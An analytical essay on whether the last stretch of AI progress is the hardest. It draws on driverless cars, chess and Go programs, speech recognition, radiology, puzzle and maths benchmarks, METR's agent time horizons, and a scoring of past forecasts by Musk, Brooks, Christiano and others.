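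Google learned early that the step from assistance to autonomy is awkward because people supervise a system less carefully as it improves. In 2012 and 2013 it let employees use its system for commuting on freeways, on condition that they kept watching the road. Cameras showed that they soon stopped paying attention, and one fell asleep. Google gave up on selling driver assistance and concentrated on cars that would never need a person to take over.

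Tesla comes closest to a counterexample. It released its Autopilot driver assistance in October 2015, kept extending it, and removed the supervisor from some of its taxis in 2026. But Tesla announced in 2016 that it was working towards full self-driving, so it was pursuing autonomy deliberately, by a different route. It launched a driverless service more than five years after Waymo. Its route also had advantages, because customers paid for the unfinished product and supplied driving data, and the hardware was cheaper. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also carry lasers.

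The companies' record therefore fits the view that full autonomy takes deliberate effort. It's a weak test, though, because nobody can start a driverless taxi service by accident. A company has to apply for permits, arrange insurance, hire remote staff and accept the blame for crashes. A driver-assistance system might become able to drive alone long before its maker was willing to test it without a driver. Aiming for autonomy wasn't enough to succeed, either. Uber sold its driverless unit in 2020, Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, closed in 2022, and Cruise followed.

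The record is more informative about billswift's suggestion on LessWrong that general AI might grow out of a working driverless car. After seventeen years and hundreds of millions of miles, Waymo has a system that can drive but can't do unrelated intellectual work, despite the rare situations it has faced and the commercial pressure to serve passengers better. The toy model of tasks and costs would predict this, since nearly all the variety in the cars' training is on the road.

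### General-purpose models in driving

General ability has instead come into cars from AI that wasn't developed specifically for driving. Early driverless software had separate components for recognising objects, predicting what they would do and choosing a path. In October 2024 Waymo's researchers described EMMA, an experimental system built from Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model. It took in camera images and a written instruction such as "turn left", and produced the car's path as text. Training it on planning, object detection and road layout together gave better results on all three than training a separate model for each, so learning some driving tasks helped with others. But EMMA could process only a few images at a time, couldn't use the laser or radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing power.

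In December 2025 Waymo described a design with two parts. One combines the data from all the sensors and reacts quickly. Waymo trained the other, slower part from Gemini so that it could use Gemini's general knowledge to interpret unusual scenes. Waymo gave the example of a burning vehicle ahead, where the lane beside it might be physically clear but a sensible driver would probably turn round. Waymo also uses a version of Genie, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, to simulate events its fleet has hardly ever met, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Nvidia and the British company Wayve have also built driving systems that combine vision and language.

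These designs lend some support to Patel's argument that ready-made common sense should shorten the long tail, since engineers at several companies now prefer to adapt a general model rather than write rules for each case. The freeway ban is a reason for caution, because it came eleven months after Waymo described its new design. The cars were still failing at construction zones, even though these appear in any large collection of text and pictures. A model that can explain what a row of cones means may still misread one in the dark at 60 miles an hour. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the slower part influences the car in such cases.

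The use of Gemini in cars also bears on whether general AI could arise by accident. Gemini could learn about fires and traffic cones from text and images even if Google didn't have driving in mind. That knowledge was a by-product that proved useful on the road, but connecting it to a car took deliberate engineering.

### Delays that had other causes

Regulation, rather than the difficulty of driving, caused some of the long wait, and comparing states gives an idea of how much. Arizona allowed driverless cars with few conditions, yet Waymo didn't open its service to the general public there until 2020. Regulation therefore can't explain most of the ten years after the demonstration, when the company was still working out how to run its cars without a driver. It has had more effect since then. Tesla still needs safety drivers in the San Francisco area, while its cars run without them in Texas.

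The effect of regulation is clearest for lorries. The company Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025, when California still didn't allow driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds on its roads. FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* attributes California's restriction partly to pressure from labour groups. The state lifted it with new rules in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In Europe, current rules let a manufacturer register at most 1,500 driverless cars of one model a year (Soha, *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*, 2026). Tesla plans to make a million Cybercabs a year in Germany from 2029, so a change in the law could matter more there than any improvement in the software.

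Regulators also keep adding to what driverless systems must do. Under California's new rules, companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, and emergency officials can order a fleet to leave an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. These duties are reasonable for a company that controls thousands of cars, but no human driver has them, so the finished system must do more than replace a driver.

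Liability is harder to separate from technical difficulty. A human driver who causes a crash usually answers only for that crash, whereas one bad crash can stop a company's entire fleet. Cruise's car failed technically when it didn't recognise that someone was underneath it, but the suspension also resulted from what the company told regulators, and General Motors could have chosen to continue. The end of Cruise is therefore better evidence of how expensive a failure can be than of how hard it was to prevent.

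The cost of sensors and cars limits the size of a company's fleet. It had less effect on when the first service began, because Google was willing to run expensive prototypes for years.

The high safety standard probably accounts for some of the delay. By the end of October 2023, Waymo's cars had driven their first 7.1 million miles with 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the service was still giving tens of thousands of rides a week at most. Waymo could perhaps have expanded sooner if society had accepted cars that were only as safe as an average driver. But it couldn't have known how safe its cars were without driving those miles, and the public would have had to accept the risk in the meantime.

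Driver assistance is a better comparison than driverless taxis for software whose mistakes do little harm. Tesla sold Autopilot for about ten years before its cars carried passengers without supervision. During that time a human driver was supposed to catch the errors, so the product could be useful with a failure rate that would have made a taxi service impossible. Similarly, a program that drafts letters for someone to check doesn't need near-perfect reliability before its makers can sell it. The people checking the letters might become inattentive, as Google's supervisors did, but someone who misses a mistake in a letter can usually correct it the next day.

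Waymo's remote assistance shows that the consequences of failure also depend on design. A car that stops and requests help has failed to drive by itself, but it usually causes only a short delay. Waymo could open its service while such requests were still common because its cars detected many of their own difficulties. The cars in the construction zones kept driving because they didn't detect that they were in difficulty. An AI system for office work could likewise enter use early if it reliably detected when it needed help, even if it needed help often.

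## Games, medicine, benchmarks and agents near the top of the scale

Driverless cars took far longer to get from a good demonstration to a public service than from nothing to the demonstration. Whether other AI projects also slowed near the end depends on how one measures progress. Grace (2013) points out in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that when progress slows on one measure, it always speeds up on some other. She notes that another percentage point of accuracy in translation arguably adds much more usefulness at around 90% than at around 30%.

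Odds of success, meaning the number of successes for every failure, are a reasonable choice because they have no ceiling. A system with a 50% success rate has odds of 1, and one with a 99% rate has odds of 99. The Elo system in chess already uses a form of this scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as much as the opponent, with a draw counting as half a win for each. A gain of 50 rating points multiplies a player's odds against any fixed opponent by 10^(50/400), or about 1.33.

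### Chess

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to superhuman level. It counts from 1957, when a program played at a rating of about 800. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match didn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. The paper therefore dates superhuman chess to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, higher than any person had been rated by 2020.

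That is an average of 43 points a year. Between 2006 and 2020 the top rating rose from 2,902 to 3,558, or 47 points a year. The association switched to faster computers in 2008, which added about 120 points to the average program's rating. Without that gain, the later rate would be about 38 points a year. Either way, improvement did not slow much at the human level. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* likewise found nearly steady progress from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of normal improvement.

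The early figures are weak, since Hans Moravec gave no source for the 800 points. Progress may also have slowed within the human range. Grace puts the best programs of 1980 at about 2,000 points, which implies gains of 52 points a year before then and 35 a year from then until Rybka. But the strongest machines of 1980 used special hardware, while Rybka ran on an ordinary computer. If Deep Blue, which also used special hardware, was roughly Kasparov's equal at about 2,850, the rate from 1980 to 1997 was 50 points a year.

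Progress looks much less even when measured against computing power. In experiments from the 1970s, searching one level deeper added about 200 rating points to chess programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. Each extra level required a computer about six times as fast. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) also found that equal improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration required exponentially more computing power.

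The last tenth of the climb was about 210 points. Grace (2015) says in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* that doubling the hardware adds 30 to 60 points. If the figure is 50, and faster hardware produced half of the 210 points while better software produced the rest, the hardware had to double 2.1 times. The finished program then used 4.3 times as much computing power as the one that was nine-tenths of the way there. By this rough calculation, the last tenth accounts for more than three-quarters of the computing power. The last-ten-percent argument is therefore roughly true of computing power in chess, but it is false of time, because computers were improving exponentially and the last tenth took no longer than the others.

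Amateur-level play by chess programs was a poor sign that championship-level play was near. In Filan's 2021 interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, Grace said that narrow AI commonly takes decades to cross the human range, although people often expect it to jump from below human level to above it. Backgammon took about two decades. Someone who lost to a chess program in 1980 had to wait 17 years to see the world champion lose to one, because the gap between a good club player and a champion is wide.

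### Go

Go programs could beat beginners by 1987 at the latest and the best human players in 2017, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). Players measure differences in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker side needs at the start. Grace estimated in a 2013 report that programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, though unevenly. In a series of matches against strong young players, the smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but didn't fall at all during a separate three-year period.

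Go programs began improving faster at the top of the human range. In 2013 the program Crazy Stone beat a top-grade professional, Yoshio Ishida, with a four-stone handicap. At a gain of one stone a year, programs would have matched such players in about 2017. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017. By October 2017 a new version could win 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points, which chess programs took roughly seven years to gain.

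Part of that speed came from extra effort. Grace found that individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the earlier programs, while a large company's AI laboratory built AlphaGo. AlphaGo also differed in method, learning from human games and from playing itself, whereas many of the older programs relied on hand-written knowledge of the game and gained little from faster computers.

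Some researchers expected that beating the best Go players would require something like human general intelligence. In 1949 Claude Shannon, a founder of computer chess, hoped that work on chess would help solve more important problems. Success at neither game led directly to general AI, and AlphaZero's skill at one game didn't transfer to another.

General AI could cross the human range much faster than chess programs did if it scales more like a brain. In what she calls a very rough calculation, based on the correlation between brain size and intelligence, Grace estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300 Elo points. At that rate, covering the 2,100 points from beginner to champion would take seven doublings, compared with 42 at the chess programs' rate of 50 points per doubling.

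### Speech and grammar

Older language software provides clearer examples of progress slowing near the top of the scale. In the results that Grace collected, the accuracy of parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, rose from at most 77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but had only reached 93.2% by 2008. The odds of success multiplied by at least 2.7 in the first three years and by only 1.5 in the next sixteen. The tests varied, so the exact ratios mean little, but the slowdown is probably real.

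Ernest Davis described a common pattern in vision and language to a correspondent of Grace's circle. An almost trivial method does surprisingly well. For instance, linking a pronoun to the most recent noun it could refer to is right about 75% or 80% of the time. Moderate work improves the results further, and a great deal of data and tuning improves them a little more. After that, he said, progress becomes extremely slow, usually while performance is still well below human ability.

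Speech recognition seemed to fit the argument that the last ten percent is hardest, until newer methods passed an apparent limit. In 2012 the speech researcher Roger K. Moore thought that software was approaching a limit, with errors in 20% to 50% of the words in ordinary conversation. In 2017 Microsoft reported that a system using deep neural networks had an error rate of about 5% on a standard set of recorded telephone calls. Moore had correctly described where the old methods were heading, but their limit was not a limit of the task.

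Removing the last errors is a separate problem. Moore had earlier extrapolated from how errors fell as training data grew, and estimated that transcription of news broadcasts would become perfect after 600,000 to 10 million hours of recordings. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours and still makes mistakes. Whisper handles many languages and recording conditions, so this is only a loose test of the estimate, but it suggests that extrapolating in a straight line to zero errors can be optimistic.

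### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He said deep learning would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

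Radiology software is in wide use, and makes up about three-quarters of the AI-based medical devices that American regulators have authorised. Many do one job, such as moving a scan with a suspected brain haemorrhage to the top of the queue or marking a suspicious area on a mammogram. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, led by Kristina Lång, an AI system selected which mammograms would be read by two radiologists and which by only one. This cut the number of readings by 44% while finding at least as many cancers. In 2022, a Lithuanian company's program received European approval to report chest X-rays without a radiologist when it classifies them as normal with high confidence.

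Radiologists still handle unusual scans, compare findings with a patient's history, discuss them with other doctors and carry out procedures such as biopsies. They are also responsible for their mistakes. A program that does well in one hospital may do worse in the next, because the scanners and patients differ. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia were significantly less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals in three of five comparisons.

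Hinton didn't say how he would measure "better". Software is near the top of the scale at deciding whether a mammogram needs a second look, but a long way down at doing a radiologist's whole job unsupervised. Nobody has tracked its odds of success at the whole job year by year, so we can't check whether progress has slowed. The number of radiologists is a poor measure of that progress, because if software makes each scan cheaper, doctors may order more scans, and hospitals might need just as many radiologists even if the software had improved exactly as Hinton expected.

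### Abstract puzzles and hard mathematics

ARC-AGI-2 is an earlier test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026, 92.5% in July and 95.0% in September. OpenAI reported the September score itself.

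In odds, this is a rise from 0.031 to 5.5 in nine months and then to 19 in the next seven. The odds grew about 178-fold in the first period and about 3.5-fold in the second, equivalent to Elo gains of about 900 and 216 points. The slowdown is large, but its size depends heavily on the measure.

| Measure | May 2025 to February 2026 | February to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained per month | 9.1 | 1.5 |
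| Monthly growth in the odds of success | 78% | 19% |
| Monthly cut in the failure rate | 18% | 15% |

The failure rate fell almost as quickly in the second period as in the first. Karpathy's nines measure failure, so anyone who had chosen his scale in advance would have seen only slightly slower progress. The odds show a sharper slowdown because they also rise steeply when a very low success rate improves. Going from 3% to 50% multiplies the odds more than 32-fold, which accounts for much of the 178-fold rise.

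The last steps are also small compared with the noise. The hidden set has 120 puzzles, so the difference between 92.5% and 95.0% is three puzzles. The scores come from different models, whose makers may have used different amounts of computing power on each puzzle. But if the last part was the hardest, it did not cause a long delay, since the best score rose from almost nothing to 95% in sixteen months.

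FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, has problems close to research level. When Epoch AI, the institute that runs FrontierMath, launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

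The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the failures in 2025 may therefore have been caused by errors in the test. With so few problems, one more correct answer near the top can also roughly double the odds, from 20.5 for a system that solves 41 of the 43 to 42 for one that solves 42. The two scores show that the last tenth of the test, however hard, took less than fourteen months, but they can't show whether progress slowed along the way.

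### When the last points measure the test

SWE-bench Verified requires a model to fix 500 real bugs from open-source software, and hidden tests check whether each fix works. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which looked like a clear case of progress slowing near the top of the scale.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct repairs. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name. The flawed problems make up 16.4% of the whole set. If their tests rejected every honest repair, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%, and a model scoring 80.9% would already have 97% of the available marks.

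The true ceiling is less certain, since some correct repairs may pass a flawed test by luck. A model can also pass by remembering the published answer, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The last few points on such a benchmark could reflect memory more than skill. OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a measure of coding ability and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and found faults in it too.

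Faulty questions are enough to slow the rise of benchmark scores near the top. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of a test's questions, a system that always gives the right answer can't score above 95%, so its odds of being marked correct can't exceed 19 to 1. These errors hardly matter when systems score 30%, but they make up a growing share of the gap to 100% as scores rise. Anyone who uses a flattening score as evidence for the last-ten-percent argument should therefore first check the questions that the best systems still get wrong.

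### How long a task an agent can finish

An AI agent that works on a computer for hours has no obvious maximum score. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures such agents by the length of task they can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. They had agents attempt the same tasks, then fitted a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

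The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for gaps like this one. As in the earlier arithmetic of compounding errors, an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake at every step, but here the steps are minutes of human work. Its chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of a certain length, as the amount of a radioactive substance does. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

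*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Setting *S*(*t*) equal to *p* and solving for *t* gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*, which is *t* = *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is 0.32*h*, the 99% horizon is 0.0145*h*, and each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

METR found in 2025 that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. If the constant-rate model is right and that pace continues, an agent needs another 6.1 doublings, or about three and a half years, to do with 99% reliability what it now does with 50%. Each nine after that takes 3.3 doublings, or about two years. In January 2026 METR estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was much shorter, at 89 days, which would reduce the time for each nine to about ten months. As in Karpathy's march of nines, each nine takes equally long, but how long depends on how fast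 the whole field is moving.

### Why reliable horizons are so short

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, fits the model badly. On METR's original set of tasks, it succeeded half the time on tasks of 289 minutes (its 50% horizon), but 80% of the time only on tasks of 27 minutes (its 80% horizon). The ratio of the second horizon to the first was 0.09, well below the 0.32 that the model predicts.

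One explanation is that the chance of a mistake falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with a curve that has one more adjustable number, *k*. In the same notation as before, it is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

If *k* is 1, this is the constant-rate model. If *k* is below 1, the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. The estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Because of these estimates, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. The table applies both versions to Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes.

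| | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| METR's estimate | 27 minutes | none |

A falling rate makes short tasks less reliable for a given 50% horizon, because more failures come early. But even a *k* of 0.6 doesn't explain the whole gap, which would take a value of about 0.48, and Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other models. Ord was puzzled by this and suspected there was too little data on any single model.

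Another explanation is that some tasks are much harder for an agent than others that take people equally long. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 650 minutes on 55% of tasks and only 10 minutes on the rest (invented figures). Its failure rate is constant on each task, but averaged over all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 91 minutes and its 80% horizon is 8 minutes, a ratio of 0.09, like Opus 4.5's. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the agent has to complete more than half of the tasks it is bad at, which it can do only if they are very short.

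Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of METR's kind can't distinguish these explanations. When the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Repeated attempts at the same task give more information. If failures were random slips, an agent would often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Zhao reports that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

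So the failures tend to be concentrated in particular tasks. This matters for the last part of the work because running the agent again, or choosing the majority answer from several runs, removes random slips but does little about a task the agent can't do. Developers have to find out what those tasks have in common. The 80% horizon could rise quickly if one missing ability causes many of the failures, but if each failure has a different cause, agents have a long tail too.

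Researchers haven't settled whether an agent's failure rate rises, falls or stays constant during a task. Zhao's analysis suggests that it doesn't steadily fall for five leading models in METR's original data, but this rests on assumptions that the data can't check, and the result for the newer set of tasks depends on how METR obtained the human times. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that failures accelerate during long business tasks and that performance can collapse within as few as sixteen steps chosen by the agent. People seem to do better on long tasks. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would imply about 0.4% success at twelve hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he noted that combining results from skilled and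 unskilled people would produce the same pattern.

### Newer horizons and their limits

In January 2026, METR replaced its original tasks with a larger set, on which Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. A correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. The 50% horizon grew quickly in early 2026, with no visible slowdown.

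METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It also warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some releases or measure them late, and the September 2026 copy had no horizon for GPT-6 Astra. A gap in the chart is therefore not a sign that progress has stopped.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* says that there are too few data to measure horizons confidently at success rates such as 95%, so every 99% horizon is an extrapolation and depends heavily on the choice of curve. Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon about a twentieth as long as METR's own curve does, although the two fit the measurements about equally well. Ord concludes that 99% horizons, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain". These data therefore don't yet show how far agents are from dependable work, even on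 software.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A computer can score each one, the agent doesn't have to deal with other agents, and it has generous resources. When METR's researchers read failed attempts, they found that agents still struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to search for information. OpenAI's research staff had to intervene in over half of their agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a length the best models should be able to manage, judging by METR's figures.

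The measure hardly works in fields where the time a person needs for a task reveals little about whether an AI system can do it. Some jobs that take people a few seconds, such as certain spatial judgements, have been hard for AI, while calculations that would take people years are easy. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) left a test out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the length of a task raised the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28.

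### What goes with a slow finish

The cases differ in how open their environments are, how serious an error is, and whether a computer can check the result. These differences plausibly affect how hard the last ten percent is.

| Case | Open surroundings | Costly errors | Automatic check | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | No | No | Yes | Steady in chess, faster in Go |
| ARC-AGI-2 | No | No | Yes | Slower in odds, but from 3% to 95% in 16 months |
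| Grammar | Partly | No | Yes, against human answers | Very slow after 90% |
| Radiology | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Unfinished after ten years |
| Driverless cars | Yes | Yes | Partly | Ten years from demonstration to public service |

An automatic check probably helps most by making it easy for a system to practise. AlphaGo could play against itself and learn from every result without a person judging who had won. It may take years to find out whether a faint shadow on a scan became a tumour, and a radiology program can learn from the outcome only if somebody records it. A product needs more nines of reliability when its errors do more harm, and it faces a wider range of rare situations when it operates in open surroundings.

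Radiology and driving combine serious errors with rare situations and weak checks, so these cases can't show which feature matters most. A task can also be slow to finish without all three. Parsers worked on fixed collections of sentences, where mistakes harmed nobody and a computer could compare every answer with a human one, yet they gained only about three points in sixteen years, seemingly because the available methods had reached their limits. Chess had none of the three features, and programs still took half a century to go from beginner to champion.

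The fast finishes may also be easier to notice. Grace warned that qualities people can measure easily may improve faster than vaguer ones, particularly when developers use the measurements to guide their work. A speech recogniser's error rate on a fixed set of recordings is easy to track, but its users may care more about the range of rooms, accents and subjects in which it works well, which is much harder to measure. Tests such as ARC-AGI-2 exist because a computer can score them, which also makes them convenient to train for. There is no comparable yearly score for settling a dispute or running a department, so if AI is progressing slowly at such work, the charts will not show it.

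## Forecasts that used these arguments, and how they turned out

Charts can't show how much work remains on abilities that nobody measures, so people often ask experts instead. Some experts have been predicting when driverless cars and general AI will arrive for more than ten years, long enough to compare their forecasts with what happened.

### Driverless cars

Elon Musk is Tesla's chief executive, and Urmson ran Aurora after leaving Google. Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems do what people want, worked outside the car industry. Brooks published a list of predictions with dates in 2018 and promised to score them every year until 2050.

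| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2019 | A million Teslas that need no human attention, in 2020 | None in 2020, and about 1,300 taxis in December 2026 | Much too early |
| Urmson, 2019 | Small-scale services within five years | Waymo opened one in 2020 | None |
| Urmson, 2019 | Tens of thousands of vehicles within five years | Waymo had nearly 3,900 in June 2026 | Too early |
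| Christiano, 2016 | 60% chance of services in ten US cities by July 2023 | One clear case, Phoenix | Too early |
| Brooks, 2018 | No service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco by the end of 2024, with remote help | Too late, on an ordinary reading |
| Brooks, 2019 | No Tesla taxis without a safety driver at the end of 2020 | None | None |
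| Brooks, January 2026 | Tesla's taxi with no steering wheel is years from realistic deployment | In commercial service in September 2026 | Too late |

Musk treated the last part of the job as small. Fortune (2019) reported his claim that every Tesla then in production already had the technology to drive itself and needed only a software update. Brooks quoted a list of Musk's earlier promises. In 2015 Musk promised "complete autonomy" by 2017, and in 2017 he thought a car that people could sleep in was about two years away. According to Condon (2025), Musk promised in 2020 that self-driving taxis would come the following year, and in January 2024 he said Tesla would have more than a million "next year for sure". He announced a wait of two years in 2015 and 2017, and of about one year in 2019, 2020 and 2024. This is close to Hartree's maxim that the time left on a project tends to stay constant.

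Electrek reports that in January 2026 Musk raised the amount of driving data Tesla needed from 6 billion miles to 10 billion. In December, Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cited a crowd-sourced count of just over 1,300 taxis, about 0.13% of a million.

Other executives did no better. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, revisited a 2017 snapshot of twenty predictions by industry executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true. His count is strict, because he doesn't accept a car as driverless if it sometimes needs a remote worker's advice.

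In an interview with Velodyne Lidar, a maker of laser sensors, Urmson expected small-scale deployments within five years, after which the technology would phase in over the "30 to 50 years" he is quoted on. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* quotes him as expecting a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles in the first stage, which was about right. He also gave the five-year figure in a post for Aurora. But one of Brooks's readers collected remarks from 2018 and 2019 in which Urmson expected tens of thousands of vehicles in the same time or less. The longer forecast can't be checked before 2049.

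Brooks was right about Tesla in 2020 but underestimated Waymo. He often predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and such predictions count as correct even if the event never happens. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" one he had not expected before 2032. He didn't consider his prediction simply wrong, because the cars have remote help and are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

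In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) dropped the objection about remote help when he scored another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. This made the prediction easier to prove wrong. He is still likely to be right, since Waymo would have to expand from about 15 metropolitan areas to 50 cities in a year. He has also sometimes been too optimistic, as when he expected a major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031. He now sees hardly any sign that one will.

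In early 2016, Christiano bet at even odds that driverless ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because everyone disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, 50 to 60% in mid-2017 and below 50% by 2018. He lost. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the subject, and people who worked on the cars had told him that even odds seemed crazy. Looking back, he thought that 30 to 40% would have been reasonable in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

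All these bets depended on nearly the same event, so they count as one wrong forecast. Christiano gave what happened a 40% probability, while a sceptic who thought ten cities had a 10% chance gave it 90%. That ratio of 2.25 to 1 is fairly weak evidence that the sceptic has better judgement.

In July 2023 he made a new estimate that ten of the 50 largest US cities would probably have a service in about two and a half years, or around January 2026. Waymo was in five cities that January and in at least 13 metropolitan areas by November, although some may not be among the 50 largest cities. His forecast was again too early, but this time probably by months rather than years.

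### Whether general AI has to wait for driverless cars

Set out in full, Brooks's argument that general AI can't come before driverless cars has four steps:

1. An AI with human-level general abilities could drive a car at least as well as a person.
2. General AI therefore can't arrive before machines can drive as people do.
3. Urmson thinks that is 30 to 50 years away, which means 2049 to 2069.
4. General AI therefore won't arrive before then.

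Brooks then called the experts in Martin Ford's book of interviews wildly optimistic on average. The four steps alone don't support this, because the average date in the book was around 2099, thirty years after the end of Urmson's range. The steps conflict only with earlier dates, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2029. Brooks's claim also depends on his belief that driving is "a very low bound", so that general AI would come long after driverless cars.

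The third step is to assume that machines won't be able to drive until driverless cars are everywhere. When a reader objected that Urmson expected working services much sooner, Brooks replied that these would be confined to limited areas and wouldn't replace human drivers one for one. Waymo's cars still don't meet that standard, but by a looser one machines have been able to drive since at least 2020, so the need to drive no longer delays general AI.

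The second step can also lead to the opposite conclusion. If any general AI could drive, then driverless cars must be at least as likely by 2040 as general AI is. Someone who gives general AI a 50% chance by 2040 can accept this and decide that Urmson was too pessimistic about cars, because the logic doesn't determine which of the two conflicting forecasts to give up.

AI progress since 2019 has counted against the idea that driving is a low bound. The best language models can solve mathematics problems close to research level and write large programs, but they can't drive a car across a city unless engineers adapt them for it. Waymo's self-driving cars can't write programs. Christiano thinks driving could easily be as hard as science or engineering, because evolution made people very good at perceiving their surroundings and reacting quickly. We may therefore underestimate how hard driving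 is. If so, a system could do most intellectual work before it could drive.

Whether that system would count as general AI depends on the definition. A system that couldn't learn to drive wouldn't meet ARC Prize's definition, which covers every skill a human can acquire. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, asks about occupations that are mainly non-physical, so its AGI wouldn't have to drive. The definition used here doesn't require driving either. So Brooks's second step is true only under definitions that include physical skills.

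### What driving suggests about general AI

In his 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever drew a milder lesson from driving. He said that if language models turned out to have little economic value, the likely reason would be that people still had to check every answer, but he didn't expect this to happen. He gave no date, so his forecast is hard to score. People do still check much of the agents' work, as OpenAI's researchers do, but they find the agents useful anyway.

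In October 2025, Karpathy thought general AI was about a decade away. Fortune (2025) reported that he called his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions. He also expected useful AI agents to take a decade to develop rather than a year.

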